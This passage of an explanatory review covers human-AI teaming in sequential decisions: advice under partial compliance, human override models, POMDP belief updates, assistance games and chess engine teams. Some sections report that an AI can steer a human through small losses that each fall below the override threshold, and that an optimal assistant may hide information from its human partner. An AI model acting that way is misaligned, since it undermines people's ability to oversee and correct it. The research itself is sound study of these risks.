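Their first algorithm is given the task and the human's policy, but not how likely the human is to follow advice. Like the method of Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues, it starts with optimistic estimates. It assumes the human will follow all advice, then lowers its estimates when the human ignores recommendations. Apart from minor factors, the number of practice runs it needs grows at most with the square of the task's length, while the comparable bound for a general-purpose method grows with the cube.

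Constant advice can be annoying, so Chen and colleagues also subtract a penalty β from the reward each time the AI gives advice. They prove that if the AI still advises, giving the best advice from that point on is worth at least β more than staying silent for the rest of the task. We can therefore raise β to find the moments that matter most.

In the driving example with 80% adherence, the app still recommends the risky route if the fee is 0.5. If the fee is 1, the app gives no advice at the start, and the driver takes the safe route. It would still give advice if the driver reached the junction, where advice is worth 8 points.

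People can also follow advice approximately. A driver told to accelerate by a certain amount may accelerate by a little less. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) models this with the function h above, which gives the probability of each action the person might take after each recommendation. This is more realistic than a single adherence rate, but requires much more data about the person.

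### When the human can override the AI

In the override model of Dimitrakakis and colleagues, the AI first commits to a policy for the whole task. The human sees this policy and responds with whatever seems best, but misjudges how likely different outcomes are. Each override carries a penalty that represents the effort of taking over. Without this penalty, the human might always take control.

This human's policy changes with the AI's, but in a fixed way, so the AI can still plan around it. Planning is harder because what the human does now depends on what the AI has committed to doing later. Dimitrakakis and colleagues work backward from the end of the task, which gives only an approximate solution.

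They tested the method on a simulated highway where faster lanes were riskier. The human overestimated the risk of an accident and wanted to drive in a slower lane than was best. An AI that knew about this error did much better than one that assumed the human judged the risks correctly. When the penalty for overriding was small, the second AI did even worse than leaving the human in charge, because the human kept overriding it. The team drove as the human would have and also incurred the override penalties.

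Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, made two changes. The human sees only the AI's next action, not its whole policy, and the AI has to learn how the human thinks. At each step:

1. The AI proposes an action.
2. The human sees it and either allows it or overrides it with another action, at a cost c.
3. The team carries out the chosen action, and both partners see which one it was.

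Each override can also carry a penalty for the AI. Designers might use this to make a self-driving car less likely to force its driver to take over.

To decide whether to override, the human has to predict what the AI will do later. Çelikok and colleagues assume an optimistic human, who expects the AI to agree with them from the next step onward. Let V(s) be the value the human expects if they get their way now and later. Let Q(s, m) be the value they expect if the AI's action m goes ahead now and they get their way afterward. Allowing the action is worth Q(s, m), and overriding it is worth V(s) − c. The human therefore overrides if and only if

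V(s) − Q(s, m) > c

A driver who thinks the best road is worth 6 and the car's choice is worth 4 will take the wheel if the penalty for doing so is less than 2. Both values come from the driver's view of the task, which may be wrong.

Under this rule, the human judges each action separately and always expects the disagreement to end there, so small perceived losses can add up over a long series of decisions. Suppose a car takes five turns that each seem 0.4 points worse to the driver than the best alternative. A driver with an override cost of 0.5 will allow all five and end up 2 points worse off by their own estimate. An AI can use this to lead a mistaken human to a better result, but if the AI is mistaken, it could lead a well-informed human to a worse one.

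The AI starts with a large set of candidate humans, who differ in their override costs and their views of the task. When the real human overrides or allows a proposal, the AI discards the candidates who would have responded differently and plans for the rest. It doesn't need to identify the human exactly, because many candidates behave the same way.

Real people are less consistent than this. *MILE* (2025), a method for teaching robots through human interventions, models a human who is more likely to step in the better their own action looks compared with the one they expect from the robot. A single override from such a human is only weak evidence about what they think.

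### Food Truck and Food Shelter

Çelikok and colleagues tested their method in two simulated worlds. In one, Food Truck, a person planning a trip in a self-driving car wants to eat at a vegan restaurant, but the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. Near the shop, the person gives in to temptation and later regrets it.

The simulated human behaves this way because of how they discount future rewards. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full value, where k measures impatience and was 7.5 in the main test. Suppose the person can take 10 points or wait four more steps for 20. When the smaller reward is 20 steps away, it feels worth 0.07 and the larger one 0.11, so the person prefers to wait. When the smaller reward is one step away, it feels worth 1.18 and the larger one 0.52, so the person takes the smaller one. The AI discounts by the same factor at every step, so its preference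 never reverses like this.

The AI knew neither k nor the override cost. With an impatient human, the result depended on the cost:

| Cost of overriding | What happened |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | The human overrode the AI and stopped for a doughnut |
| 0.21 to about 0.4 | The human accepted a detour around the shop, two steps longer than the best route |
| Above about 0.4 | The AI took the best route, past the shop |

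In the middle range, the AI first tried the best route, and the human overrode it near the shop. On later trips the AI turned off earlier, before the human was strongly tempted. This detour took two extra steps, which the human would have liked to save, but not enough to take over the driving. An AI travelling alone would have no reason to take the detour.

In Food Shelter, the team collects food that appears at random places on a grid and rebuilds a shelter that sometimes collapses. Every move has a 10% chance of going wrong. The human believed the chance was 55% for straight moves and 100% for diagonal ones, and so avoided useful diagonal moves. The penalty for overriding the AI was only 0.05. The AI worked out how the human thought within about 10 of the 100 steps, and learned when the human would allow a diagonal move. The team did better than the human alone, and better than when the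 AI ignored the human's views and proposed whatever it thought best.

Çelikok and colleagues then swapped the two views, so that the human was right and the AI was wrong. An AI that ignored the human did very badly because the human kept overriding it. An AI that learned from the overrides ended up doing about as well as the human alone. It learned which actions the human would allow, and it had a reason to stick to them because it lost 0.2 points with each override. A high penalty on the human for overriding would probably have let more of the AI's bad moves through, though such a penalty helps when the AI is right.

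These experiments are evidence of augmentation, but not of complementarity. In Food Truck and the first Food Shelter test, the AI had the correct view of the task, so nothing could outperform an AI that planned perfectly and acted alone. In the swapped test, the team came close to the human's score but didn't beat it.

The humans were also all simulated. They followed exactly the override rule that the AI used to predict them, and the AI's set of candidates covered the ways they could behave. This is close to the best case for learning about a partner. However, in simulations for *Multi-view Sequential Games*, Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues (2017) found that an AI could help even if its beliefs about the human were inaccurate.

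### What fails when people adapt

Experiments show that how often people follow advice depends on the advice itself. In *When Suboptimal Rules*, Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015) had people bid for a company worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely. The company was worth x times as much to the buyer, and the owner accepted any offer above its value to them. If x is 1.6, the best offer is zero, which most people find hard to believe. An accepted offer of 50, for example, buys a company worth on average 25 to the owner and 40 to the buyer, for an expected loss of 10.

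One group received the optimal advice. Another received more intuitive advice, such as offering about 11 instead of nothing when x was 1.6. When x was above 2 and the best offer was 100, 64% of offers in the intuitive-advice group were within 10 of the best one, compared with 43% in the optimal-advice group. When x was below 2, the figures were 40% for intuitive advice and 35% for optimal advice. So even in single decisions, the best advice can differ from the best action, because people are more likely to accept some advice than other advice.

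But these participants didn't see their results until the end, so they couldn't learn between rounds whether the advice was good. In *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction*, Levy and Sarne (2016) tested repeated advice on 500 people in a similar game about buying a car. There, the kind of advice that had worked better in single decisions did worse than the optimal advice. An AI that treated people's earlier responses as fixed would have chosen the wrong kind of advice.

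In Levy and Sarne's study, people earned higher profits with an adviser that started with intuitive recommendations and gradually moved toward the optimal ones. The early recommendations were meant to build trust so that people would follow the optimal ones later. A second adviser, designed to limit regret, made people more satisfied, but profit and satisfaction were only weakly related, so designers can't assume that an adviser people like also helps them.

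If people adapt predictably, the AI can include their trust in the state and plan for how its advice will change that trust. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026) does this for software that recommends daily treatment. Each patient's level of engagement determines how likely they are to follow a recommendation. A demanding recommendation can lower engagement, and successfully following one can either tire patients or give them confidence. The software may therefore do better to recommend something easy today so that the patient is still willing to follow its advice next week.

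This makes the human part of the environment again, but the AI now has to learn how each person's engagement changes. Some of the evidence is missing, because when the AI recommends what the person would have done anyway, nobody can tell whether the person followed the advice, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet point out. The person may also have trouble learning about the AI. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe work by de Véricourt and Gurkan on decisions such as whether to take a biopsy, where the doctor finds out whether the AI was right only if the biopsy goes ahead. Even a rational doctor may never learn how good the AI is, and may keep overruling it some of the time.

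The override rule has a similar weakness. It assumes the human expects the AI to agree from the next step onward, however often the AI has disagreed before. A real passenger might notice that the car always turns off before the doughnut shop, and start to override it there. Dimitrakakis and colleagues allow for some adaptation, since their human responds to the AI's whole policy, as someone might after long experience with it. But that human's beliefs about the road never change. Experience with a car that drives safely in the fast lane would probably also correct a driver's exaggerated fear of accidents.

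A more cautious approach is to plan for the lowest adherence that seems plausible. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this advice has the best guaranteed result even if adherence changes from step to step and drops at the worst moments, as long as it never falls below that minimum. In the driving example, if adherence is always at least 70%, recommending the risky route earns at least 6.7 on average. If adherence could fall to 50%, the app should recommend the safe route.

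The guarantee still assumes that people who ignore the advice do what they did before they had the AI. A doctor who has relied on software for years may have lost some of the skill needed to decide without it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how to plan for the worst of a set of possible human policies, but the designers have to include in that set the policy the doctor will actually fall back on.

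## Theory: hidden states and partners who believe different things

The guarantees so far assume that both partners see everything that matters. In most real teams, part of the state is hidden, and the partners infer it from different evidence or with different assumptions. The standard model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). After each action, the decision-maker sees only an observation, such as a sensor reading, whose probability depends on the new state.

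A common test problem is RockSample, in which a rover has to collect good rocks and leave bad ones. The rover knows where the rocks are but not which are good. It can measure a rock from anywhere, but readings are less reliable from further away. In the version that Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022) use in *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, the rover gains 10 points for collecting a good rock and loses 10 for a bad one.

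Bayes' rule turns observations into beliefs. If b(s) is the probability of state s before action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum over all the states the world might have been in gives the probability that the action leads to the new state s′. O(o | s′, a) is the probability of the observation if the new state is s′. The symbol ∝ means that we then rescale the results to add up to 1.

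Suppose a rock is equally likely to be good or bad, and the sensor is right 90% of the time. After a good reading, the probability that the rock is good is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%. Collecting it is now worth 8 points on average, compared with 0 before the reading. Measuring can therefore be worthwhile even though it earns no points directly. A POMDP policy chooses actions based on the belief because the state is hidden.

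### The human's memory as part of the state

A person who can't see the state acts on what they remember. Çelikok and colleagues represent such a person as a controller with a set of possible memories, a rule for choosing actions from the current memory, and a rule for updating the memory after each action and observation. These rules can stay fixed even if the person acts differently in the same place, because their memory has changed. For example, a driver who would follow advice to cross a bridge will ignore it after hearing that the bridge is closed.

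The AI therefore has to plan for pairs, each made up of a state s and a human memory i. If we leave out the AI's own observations, the probability that its move m leads to a new pair is

P(s′, i′ | s, i, m) = Σ h(a | i, m) × P(s′ | s, a) × O(o | s′, a) × β(i′ | i, a, o)

The sum is over the actions a the human might carry out and the observations o the human might receive. As in the previous section, h describes how the human responds to the AI, but it now depends on the human's memory instead of the state. The rule β updates the memory.

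The AI usually cannot fully observe either the state of the world or the human's memory, so finding its best response means solving a POMDP over pairs of the two. Standard planning methods still work, but the problem is larger. For example, four rocks that can each be good or bad have 16 possible states. If the human remembers each rock as good, bad or unknown, there are 81 possible memories and therefore 1,296 pairs.

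Keeping track of the memory can change what the AI should do. An AI that is certain a rock is good learns nothing by measuring it again, but it might still do so to let the human see the result.

### Why switching can lose its guarantee

Max-following gives each step to the partner who would do better by finishing the task alone from that point. The proof that this never does worse than the better partner alone assumes that a partner who takes over does as well from then on as if they had worked alone from the start. That assumption can fail if the new partner missed something while the other was acting.

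Suppose a robot must drive past a gauge that shows which of two valves to turn, and then turn that valve. A human operator gets the robot to the valves 90% of the time and, having read the gauge, turns the right one 90% of the time, for a success rate of 81%. The AI always gets there and turns the right valve 84% of the time. Max-following lets the AI drive, because 84% is higher than 81%, and switches to the human at the valves, where the human's record is 90% and the AI's is 84%. But if the human didn't read the gauge while the AI was driving, they have to guess, and the team succeeds only 50% of the time.

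The guarantee holds again if the selector counts the human's memory as part of the state. It then assigns the human a 90% chance of success at the valves after seeing the gauge and 50% otherwise. A better design would show the human the gauge while the AI drives, so that the team succeeds 90% of the time.

A selector can also misjudge the partners because it doesn't know what the human sees. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement with Human-AI Teams* (2023) gives an example with two equally likely situations, which the human can partly tell apart and the AI can't. With its losses rewritten as rewards, the example is:

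| | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1 |

The human picks the better action 80% of the time and earns 1.2 on average. The AI does best by always taking action 1, which earns 1. But in the records of the human's decisions, action 1 earned 1.6 on average, because the human mostly took it in situation A. A selector that used 1.6 as its estimate for the AI would replace the human with the AI, which would earn only 1. The paper's method assumes the worst result for the AI that is consistent with the records, and so keeps the human.

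Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026) point out in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* that doctors can outperform even a treatment rule learned from a large, perfectly run randomised trial if they notice things the trial didn't record. They propose following the doctor at first, then switching permanently to an algorithm at a time that can differ between patients. The algorithm uses the doctor's earlier choices as evidence of what the doctor saw.

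Rules that allow one handover from human to algorithm include switching immediately, which leaves every decision to the algorithm, and never switching, which leaves every decision to the human. The best such rule is therefore at least as good as either partner alone, and in some tasks it is better than both. A single handover also avoids the need to ask doctors what they would have done after the algorithm takes over. Their answers may become unreliable, because they have little reason to work out decisions they are no longer making.

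The human's choice can be useful evidence even when it is wrong. If the human in the table picked the worse action 80% of the time, they would earn 0.3 on average. An AI that asked for their choice and did the opposite would earn 1.2, more than the 1 it could earn alone. Laurendeau and colleagues note that doing the opposite of what the human chose can be the best rule. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) treat the general case in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* and find that when important factors are unobserved, a policy that takes the person's intended action into account generally outperforms a fully autonomous one.

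Researchers still have to estimate the best rule from data, which may not include the human's choices. A trial of chronic back pain treatments in 630 patients didn't record what their doctors would have recommended. To illustrate their method, Laurendeau and colleagues had to suppose they also had records of 1,000 patients whose doctors chose the treatment.

### When each partner has private information

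Assistance games are models in which a human and an AI share a goal, but the AI doesn't know exactly what the human wants. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues' (2024) *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, each partner may also know something about the world that the other doesn't. In one example, a human wants to delete some files and the AI has obtained code to do it. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the AI knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code earns:

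| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code earns 0. A human deciding alone would run the code only on version 2.0 and earn 1 on average. An AI deciding alone would run only legacy code and earn 0.5 on average. But if the AI runs legacy code itself and leaves modern code to the human, who runs it only on version 2.0, the team earns 1.75 on average. The team outperforms both partners even though neither tells the other what they know. If they could share all they know, they would earn 2 on average.

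Garber and colleagues prove that if one partner knows everything the other knows, that partner can decide alone as well as the two can together. In their model, complementarity therefore requires each partner to know something the other doesn't. They assume a single decision and partners who reason perfectly, so differences in ability play no role.

They also show that better information never lowers the best result the team can achieve, as long as each partner considers what the other's behaviour reveals. In the example, the AI asks the human only about modern code, so the human can infer from being asked that the code is modern. If the human ignores such clues, giving the human more information can make the team do worse.

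Longer tasks are much harder to solve. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that finding the best pair of policies is NEXP-hard, so no fast method works for every such task. This is one reason to fix the human's policy and look only for the AI's best response to it.

That best reply may involve hiding information. Emmons and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the AI shares the human's goal, for example if the human makes more mistakes when shown everything. A human who knows the AI's policy can allow for the missing information and still assign accurate probabilities, though with more uncertainty. Real users rarely know the policy, so they could easily assume an edited display is complete.

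### The belief alignment problem

Partners can disagree even when they have the same goal and have seen the same observations. Çelikok and colleagues call this the belief alignment problem and illustrate it with RockSample. The AI correctly assumes that the rover's sensor works well at a distance, while the human thinks it is nearly useless except directly above a rock, where it has no noise. The AI therefore plans to measure every rock from the starting corner and collect only the good ones, but the human wants to drive to each rock before measuring it.

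The human can override the AI, so the AI needs a plan the human will accept. In Food Truck, it compromised by taking a detour. Here, it could move closer to a rock before measuring it, but the human might still distrust the reading and stop the rover from collecting the rock. Repeated measurements could eventually persuade the human, but they might take longer than driving to all the rocks.

Suppose the prior probability that a rock is good is 50%. The AI correctly believes the sensor is 90% accurate, while the human thinks it is 55% accurate and won't allow the AI to collect a rock unless the human is at least 80% sure it is good. Each good reading multiplies the odds that the rock is good by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 for the AI, but only by 0.55 / 0.45 ≈ 1.22 for the human. A bad reading divides the odds by the same number, so each partner's confidence depends on how many more good readings than bad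 ones there have been.

| Good readings minus bad readings | AI's belief that the rock is good | Human's belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 55% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 59.9% |
| 4 | 99.98% | 69.1% |
| 6 | Over 99.99% | 76.9% |
| 7 | Over 99.99% | 80.3% |

The human needs seven more good readings than bad ones. Since the sensor is wrong one time in ten, this takes almost nine measurements on average if the rock is good. If each measurement deducts a point, persuading the human uses up most of the 10 points the rock is worth. The AI may do better to drive to the rock and measure it there, or to give up on it.

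Çelikok and colleagues prove a limit on how far apart the partners' beliefs can be after the next step. Let D be the gap between their beliefs now, and D′ the gap after the next action and observation. The measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the beliefs are identical and grows as they diverge. If both partners know how actions change the world, the AI is right about the sensor, and the team follows a fixed policy, then

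E[D′] ≤ (1 − α) D + 3κ√ε − (κD / (√2 log(1/μ)))²

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures the extent to which random change in the world makes old beliefs irrelevant. If the rocks changed at random every night, yesterday's disagreements about them would no longer matter, and α would be 1. In RockSample the rocks never change, so α is 0 and this term does not change the gap.

κ measures how much the observations reveal, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. It depends on the team's actions, since a rover that never measures anything learns nothing about the rocks. The human's error about the sensor is at most ε, again measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The middle term, 3κ√ε, is included because an observation can move the partners' beliefs further apart when they interpret it differently.

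The last term represents how evidence brings the partners' beliefs together. It grows with how much the observations reveal and how much the partners initially disagree. Both partners give every state a probability of at least μ. When μ is tiny, this term shrinks, so the theorem guarantees less convergence if a partner may have almost ruled out the true state.

In our example, the partners start with the same belief, so the gap D is 0. It grows to 0.29 after one good reading and 0.45 after two, so the first readings increase the disagreement. The theorem allows a gap of up to 1.30 after the first reading, far above the actual 0.29, so the theorem is more useful for understanding what affects the gap than for predicting its size.

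When the world doesn't change at random, the AI aligns beliefs mainly by collecting more evidence, which takes time. Çelikok and colleagues also prove that if each action's result is certain and no action turns two different states into the same one, acting without observing leaves the gap between the partners' beliefs unchanged. For example, driving around without observing the rocks doesn't reduce a disagreement about them.

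The paper doesn't test this trade-off in simulation, and its theorem assumes the human never changes their mind about the sensor. A real person who drove to one rock and found the distant reading was right would probably trust the next reading more. Showing the human the sensor's track record could therefore be easier than persuading them about each rock.

### Suggestions and overrides as evidence

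Information can also flow the other way, from the human to the AI. Asmar and Kochenderfer give the example of a pilot who knows there is another aircraft to the left, but hears an air traffic controller recommend a left turn. The pilot might infer that there is something worse ahead, such as high ground. In their model, an AI agent controls the task and a partner suggests actions. The agent treats each suggestion σ as another observation:

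b′(s′) ∝ p(σ | s′) × O(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The new factor, p(σ | s′), is the probability that the partner would suggest σ if the state were s′. The agent estimates it from its own policy, by working out what it would do if it knew the state. In one version, the partner suggests that action with probability τ and otherwise picks another at random. In the other, better actions are more likely:

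p(σ | s) ∝ exp(λQ(s, σ))

Q(s, σ) is the value of taking action σ in state s and acting optimally afterward, and λ measures the partner's reliability. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, a partner with λ = 0 suggests each a third of the time. With λ = 1, the partner suggests them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time.

An override can be evidence in the same way. Suppose a self-driving car's software estimates a 30% chance that the road ahead is blocked. If the driver would take over 80% of the time when it is blocked and 10% of the time when it is clear, an override raises the chance to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07) = 77%. But a driver who takes over near a doughnut shop may simply want to stop there, which would make the override weaker evidence about the road. The AI needs beliefs about both the world and the driver to tell the difference.

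Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method with simulated partners. In a RockSample task with four rocks, the agent scored 10.1 alone. With a partner who knew which rocks were good, the agent scored 16.9 when it followed every suggestion, and the partner had to correct its plan 8.4 times per run. When the agent used the suggestions as evidence, it scored 16.4 with only 2.8 corrections, because it could remember what a suggestion implied about a rock.

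With suggestions, the agent could also outperform what either it or its partner achieved alone when the partner knew less. In one test, the partner began only 75% sure of each rock's true quality. An agent that always obeyed this partner scored 13.7, which is in effect the partner's solo score. An agent that used the first version of the model, with τ = 0.99, scored 14.6. The second version did no better than always obeying, so the result depended on how the agent interpreted the suggestions.

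These agents used a fixed estimate of their partner's reliability. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) makes that reliability, λ, part of the hidden state. The agent keeps a joint belief about the world and its partner's reliability, which can take five levels from random to almost perfect. When a suggestion makes little sense given its other evidence, the agent trusts its partner less and also changes its view of the world.

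One test was Tag, in which the agent chases an opponent it usually can't see. Each move costs a point, a successful tag earns 10 and a failed one costs 10. The average scores were:

| Partner's reliability | Agent alone | Agent always obeys | Agent learns how far to trust the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | −10.7 | −13.7 | −8.0 |
| λ = 2 | −10.7 | −7.7 | −5.0 |
| λ = 5 | −10.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 |

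If we again take the obedient agent's score as the partner's solo score, the team outperformed both the agent and the partner at every level, so the agent benefited from listening even to a partner who did worse alone than it did. The partner knew where the opponent was but sometimes chose badly, while the agent chose well but didn't know where the opponent was.

A partner's reliability can also change, for instance when the partner gets tired. When the partner's suggestions got worse, an agent that allowed a 5% chance of a change at each step recovered faster than one that assumed reliability was constant. But allowing for change also makes the agent keep forgetting what it has learned about a partner who hasn't changed.

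Asmar and Kochenderfer also let the agent decide when to ask for a suggestion. In Tag, an agent that wrongly assumed a random partner was reliable asked about 22 times per round and scored −15.0, worse than working alone. An agent that learned about the partner's reliability soon stopped asking and scored −11.3. But in RockSample, where each question took a point off the score, the learning agents never asked, even when the partner was almost perfect, so they never found out how good the partner was. An agent that assumed its partner was reliable scored 11.8 with the best partner, compared with 10.2 for an agent working alone.

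All the partners in these tests were programs, and most chose suggestions using the formula that the agent assumed. The agent still benefited from one partner that didn't use the formula and gave a direction only when the opponent was near certain walls. A human partner could cause the double counting described earlier. If someone glanced at a map once and said "left" five times, the agent would count one piece of evidence five times.

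### When the hidden state is in the human

The AI may also need to infer something about the person, such as whether they will accept help. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*. Participants steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake with holes and slippery squares. The human and the robot could each check only whether neighbouring squares were slippery, and both were sometimes wrong. The robot could carry out the person's move, block it or replace it with its own, with or without an explanation.

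In a first study, with data from 29 people, teams scored higher when the robot intervened than when it never did. They scored highest when it took control, but most people liked this style least. Natarajan and colleagues then built a robot that started with a broad belief about how likely a person was to comply, updated that belief after each response and used it to plan its interventions. In a second study, with data from 25 people, teams scored higher with this robot than with one that intervened by fixed rules, and 68% of participants preferred it to the alternatives. The studies show augmentation, but they can't show complementarity because they didn't include the robot's score alone.

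In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model how unnecessary advice can make a person less willing to follow later advice. The hidden state is the person's engagement θ, the probability that they follow the next piece of advice. If they get advice they didn't need, engagement falls to θ(1 − η). If the advice prevents a mistake, or the person ignores it and makes one, engagement rises to θ + (1 − θ)η. The number η sets how fast engagement changes and is 0.3 in the main simulation.

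Suppose a fully engaged person receives five unnecessary warnings in a row. Their engagement falls to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If they then face an unfamiliar task that they would get right 30% of the time alone, the AI's advice raises their success rate to only 42%. If the AI had not given those warnings, its advice would have raised the rate to 100%.

The person's response to advice now varies with their engagement, but engagement changes by a fixed rule, so the AI can treat it as part of the person's memory and still solve a POMDP. The designer also doesn't have to choose a penalty for giving advice, as they do in Chen and colleagues' model, because the AI can work out how advice now will affect the person's response later.

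In a simulation that alternated between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, the person made the right decision 91% of the time when the AI planned its advice this way, compared with 85% when the AI always gave advice and 77% when it never did. The planning AI gave no advice during familiar tasks, which the person always got right anyway. When Steyvers and Mayer lowered the person's accuracy on familiar tasks to 80% or less, the best policy was to always give advice, and planning no longer made a difference.

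The AI's advice was always correct in these simulations, so the AI alone would have scored 100% and complementarity was impossible. Steyvers and Mayer also assume that people know what they would have done without the advice, and they haven't yet tested the model on real behaviour. If the AI gives advice only when a task is difficult, real people may start to take its silence as a sign that they are right and check their work less carefully.

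## Simulations: chess engines paired with models of human players

Most of the simulated people in the theoretical studies followed hand-written rules. In chess, researchers can instead use a model trained on millions of human moves. A chess game is also a long series of decisions with a clear result. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, note that few fields combine fixed rules, experienced human players, machines that beat them and decisions whose quality researchers can check. Yet of the 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 that they classified, only seven evaluated how well people and AI perform together, and their classification doesn't separate complementarity from augmentation.

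### Maia, Leela and Stockfish

Stockfish is a conventional chess engine that searches possible continuations and scores the resulting positions. At a greater search depth, it looks more moves ahead and plays better. Leela is an open-source version of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Leela has never trained on human games and is known for its alien style.

Maia is a behavioural clone that McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) to match human play at different levels of skill. They took the kind of neural network that Leela uses and trained it on games from the website Lichess to predict the move a person made. Maia has nine versions, each for players within a 100-point rating range. Ratings measure playing strength. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them,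 counting a draw as half a win. Players rated 1100 are stronger than about 20% of those on Lichess, and players rated 1900 are stronger than about 83%.

A weakened Leela would be a poor substitute for a model of human players. Maia Chess's *Introducing Maia* reports that each version of Leela got steadily better or steadily worse at predicting human moves as the players' ratings rose, and none captured play at one particular level.

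### What a clone can stand for

A clone is usually judged by how often the move it rates most likely is the one a person played. A typical position has more than 30 legal moves, so random guesses would be right about 3% of the time. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), Zhang, Jacob and colleagues found that Maia matched 51.6% of the moves in 884,049 positions from online games. Their own clone, Allie, which also takes into account the earlier moves of the game, matched 55.7%. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues introduced a newer clone, Maia-3, in *Chessformer* (2026). Its largest version matched 57.1% on the same set of games, according to *Matilda* (2026), a paper on combining such clones with search.

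A mismatch between the clone's move and the human's isn't always a failure, because two equally strong players often choose different moves. But a clone that always plays the most likely move can be unlike any real player. If 70% of players at some level avoid a trap, the clone avoids it every time. It makes the mistakes that are common at its level but not the occasional blunders.

A clone also represents a group of players better than an individual player. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026), retraining a later version of Maia on individual players' games improved its accuracy by only 0.5% on average. The researchers concluded that accuracy is a weak measure of whether a clone captures a player's style.

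Strong players are especially hard to imitate. Maia predicts a move directly from the position, without looking ahead, and *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) notes that it doesn't explicitly model the thinking behind human decisions. Zhang and colleagues found that Maia scored only 12.5% in online games against people rated above 2400. Allie came much closer to these players' strength when it searched ahead, searching more in positions where a person would think longer. Simulations with Maia are therefore more informative about amateurs than about masters.

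Another concern is that a team may reach positions unlike those in the clone's training data. Shoresh and Loewenstein looked for signs of this in 10,000 positions where Maia and Leela disagreed. Maia captured pieces, gave check and castled more often than Leela, in line with known human biases. People also tend to avoid backward moves, but Maia didn't. The comparison shows that Maia still differed from Leela in mostly human ways, but it doesn't show that a person would have played Maia's moves.

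### A team of near equals

In Shoresh and Loewenstein's 2025 simulations, Maia 1900 and Leela each proposed a move in every position. The team played the move if they agreed, and a selector picked one of the two if they didn't. Both partners played without search, and the researchers chose a Leela network slightly weaker than Maia, so Leela was not superhuman here. The opponent was Stockfish at search depth 1, its weakest setting in these tests.

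Each team played 1,000 games, starting from each of 500 opening positions once as White and once as Black. A team's score is its wins plus half its draws, divided by the number of games.

| Player or selector | Score |
|---|---|
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Team, expert selector at search depth 1 | 0.4775 |
| Team, expert selector, best result with deeper search | 0.501 |
| Team, learned selector | 0.5435 |
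| Team, approximate oracle | 0.799 |

A selector that tossed a coin scored between Maia and Leela. With every selector in the table, the team outperformed both partners.

The expert selector is another copy of Stockfish, which scores both proposals and picks the better one. Increasing its search depth from 1 to as much as 15 raised the team's score by at most about 0.02. At depth 15, the expert would have scored 0.942 if it had played the games itself.

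The extra skill helps so little because of the continuation error. The expert scores each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela will play it. Shoresh and Loewenstein compare this to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty experts have in imagining what others don't know. The learned selector scored higher with the same two partners, even though it couldn't search ahead. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that both proposals were often too bad for any selector to help much.

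Shoresh and Loewenstein trained the learned selector by repeating three steps:

1. The team plays a set of games with the current selector, and the researchers record every position where the partners disagree.
2. From each of these positions, they play the game out after Maia's move and after Leela's move, with the current selector making the later choices.
3. They use the results to train a new selector to recognise which partner's move leads to the better outcome.

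This method avoids the continuation error because it evaluates each move by the results this team goes on to achieve. The selector receives only the position, not the proposed moves, so it has to learn which partner to choose in each kind of position rather than which of two moves is better.

The learned selector achieved about 36% of the oracle's improvement, compared with 25% for the best expert. Its lead over the best expert, about four points, is less certain than its lead over Maia, because with 1,000 games per team, chance can easily shift the difference between two scores by two points. The selector was also trained for these two partners and this opponent, so it might do worse with others.

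### What the learned selector picked up

Nobody taught the selector the rules of chess, so Shoresh and Loewenstein examined what it had learned. Its network gives each square an attention score, which determines how much that square contributes to the result. Across more than 8,000 positions, occupied squares got more attention than empty ones, and attacked pieces got more than safe ones. When the researchers shuffled the pieces at random, attacked pieces no longer got extra attention. The selector had apparently learned something about how pieces threaten each other, just from the results of games.

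The network might then have become a chess expert itself, predicting both partners' moves and judging which was better. The researchers found no sign of this. Attention scores were no higher for the squares involved in Maia's and Leela's moves than for those involved in Stockfish's moves or random legal ones. These scores are only indirect evidence, though, because they don't show how a network uses the information.

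They also compared the positions where the selector chose Maia with those where it chose Leela, using 15 features that a chess player would understand. The averages suggest that it chose Maia more often when the team was already ahead:

| Average feature of the position | Selector chose Maia | Selector chose Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the team's pieces, in points | 28.2 | 28.7 |
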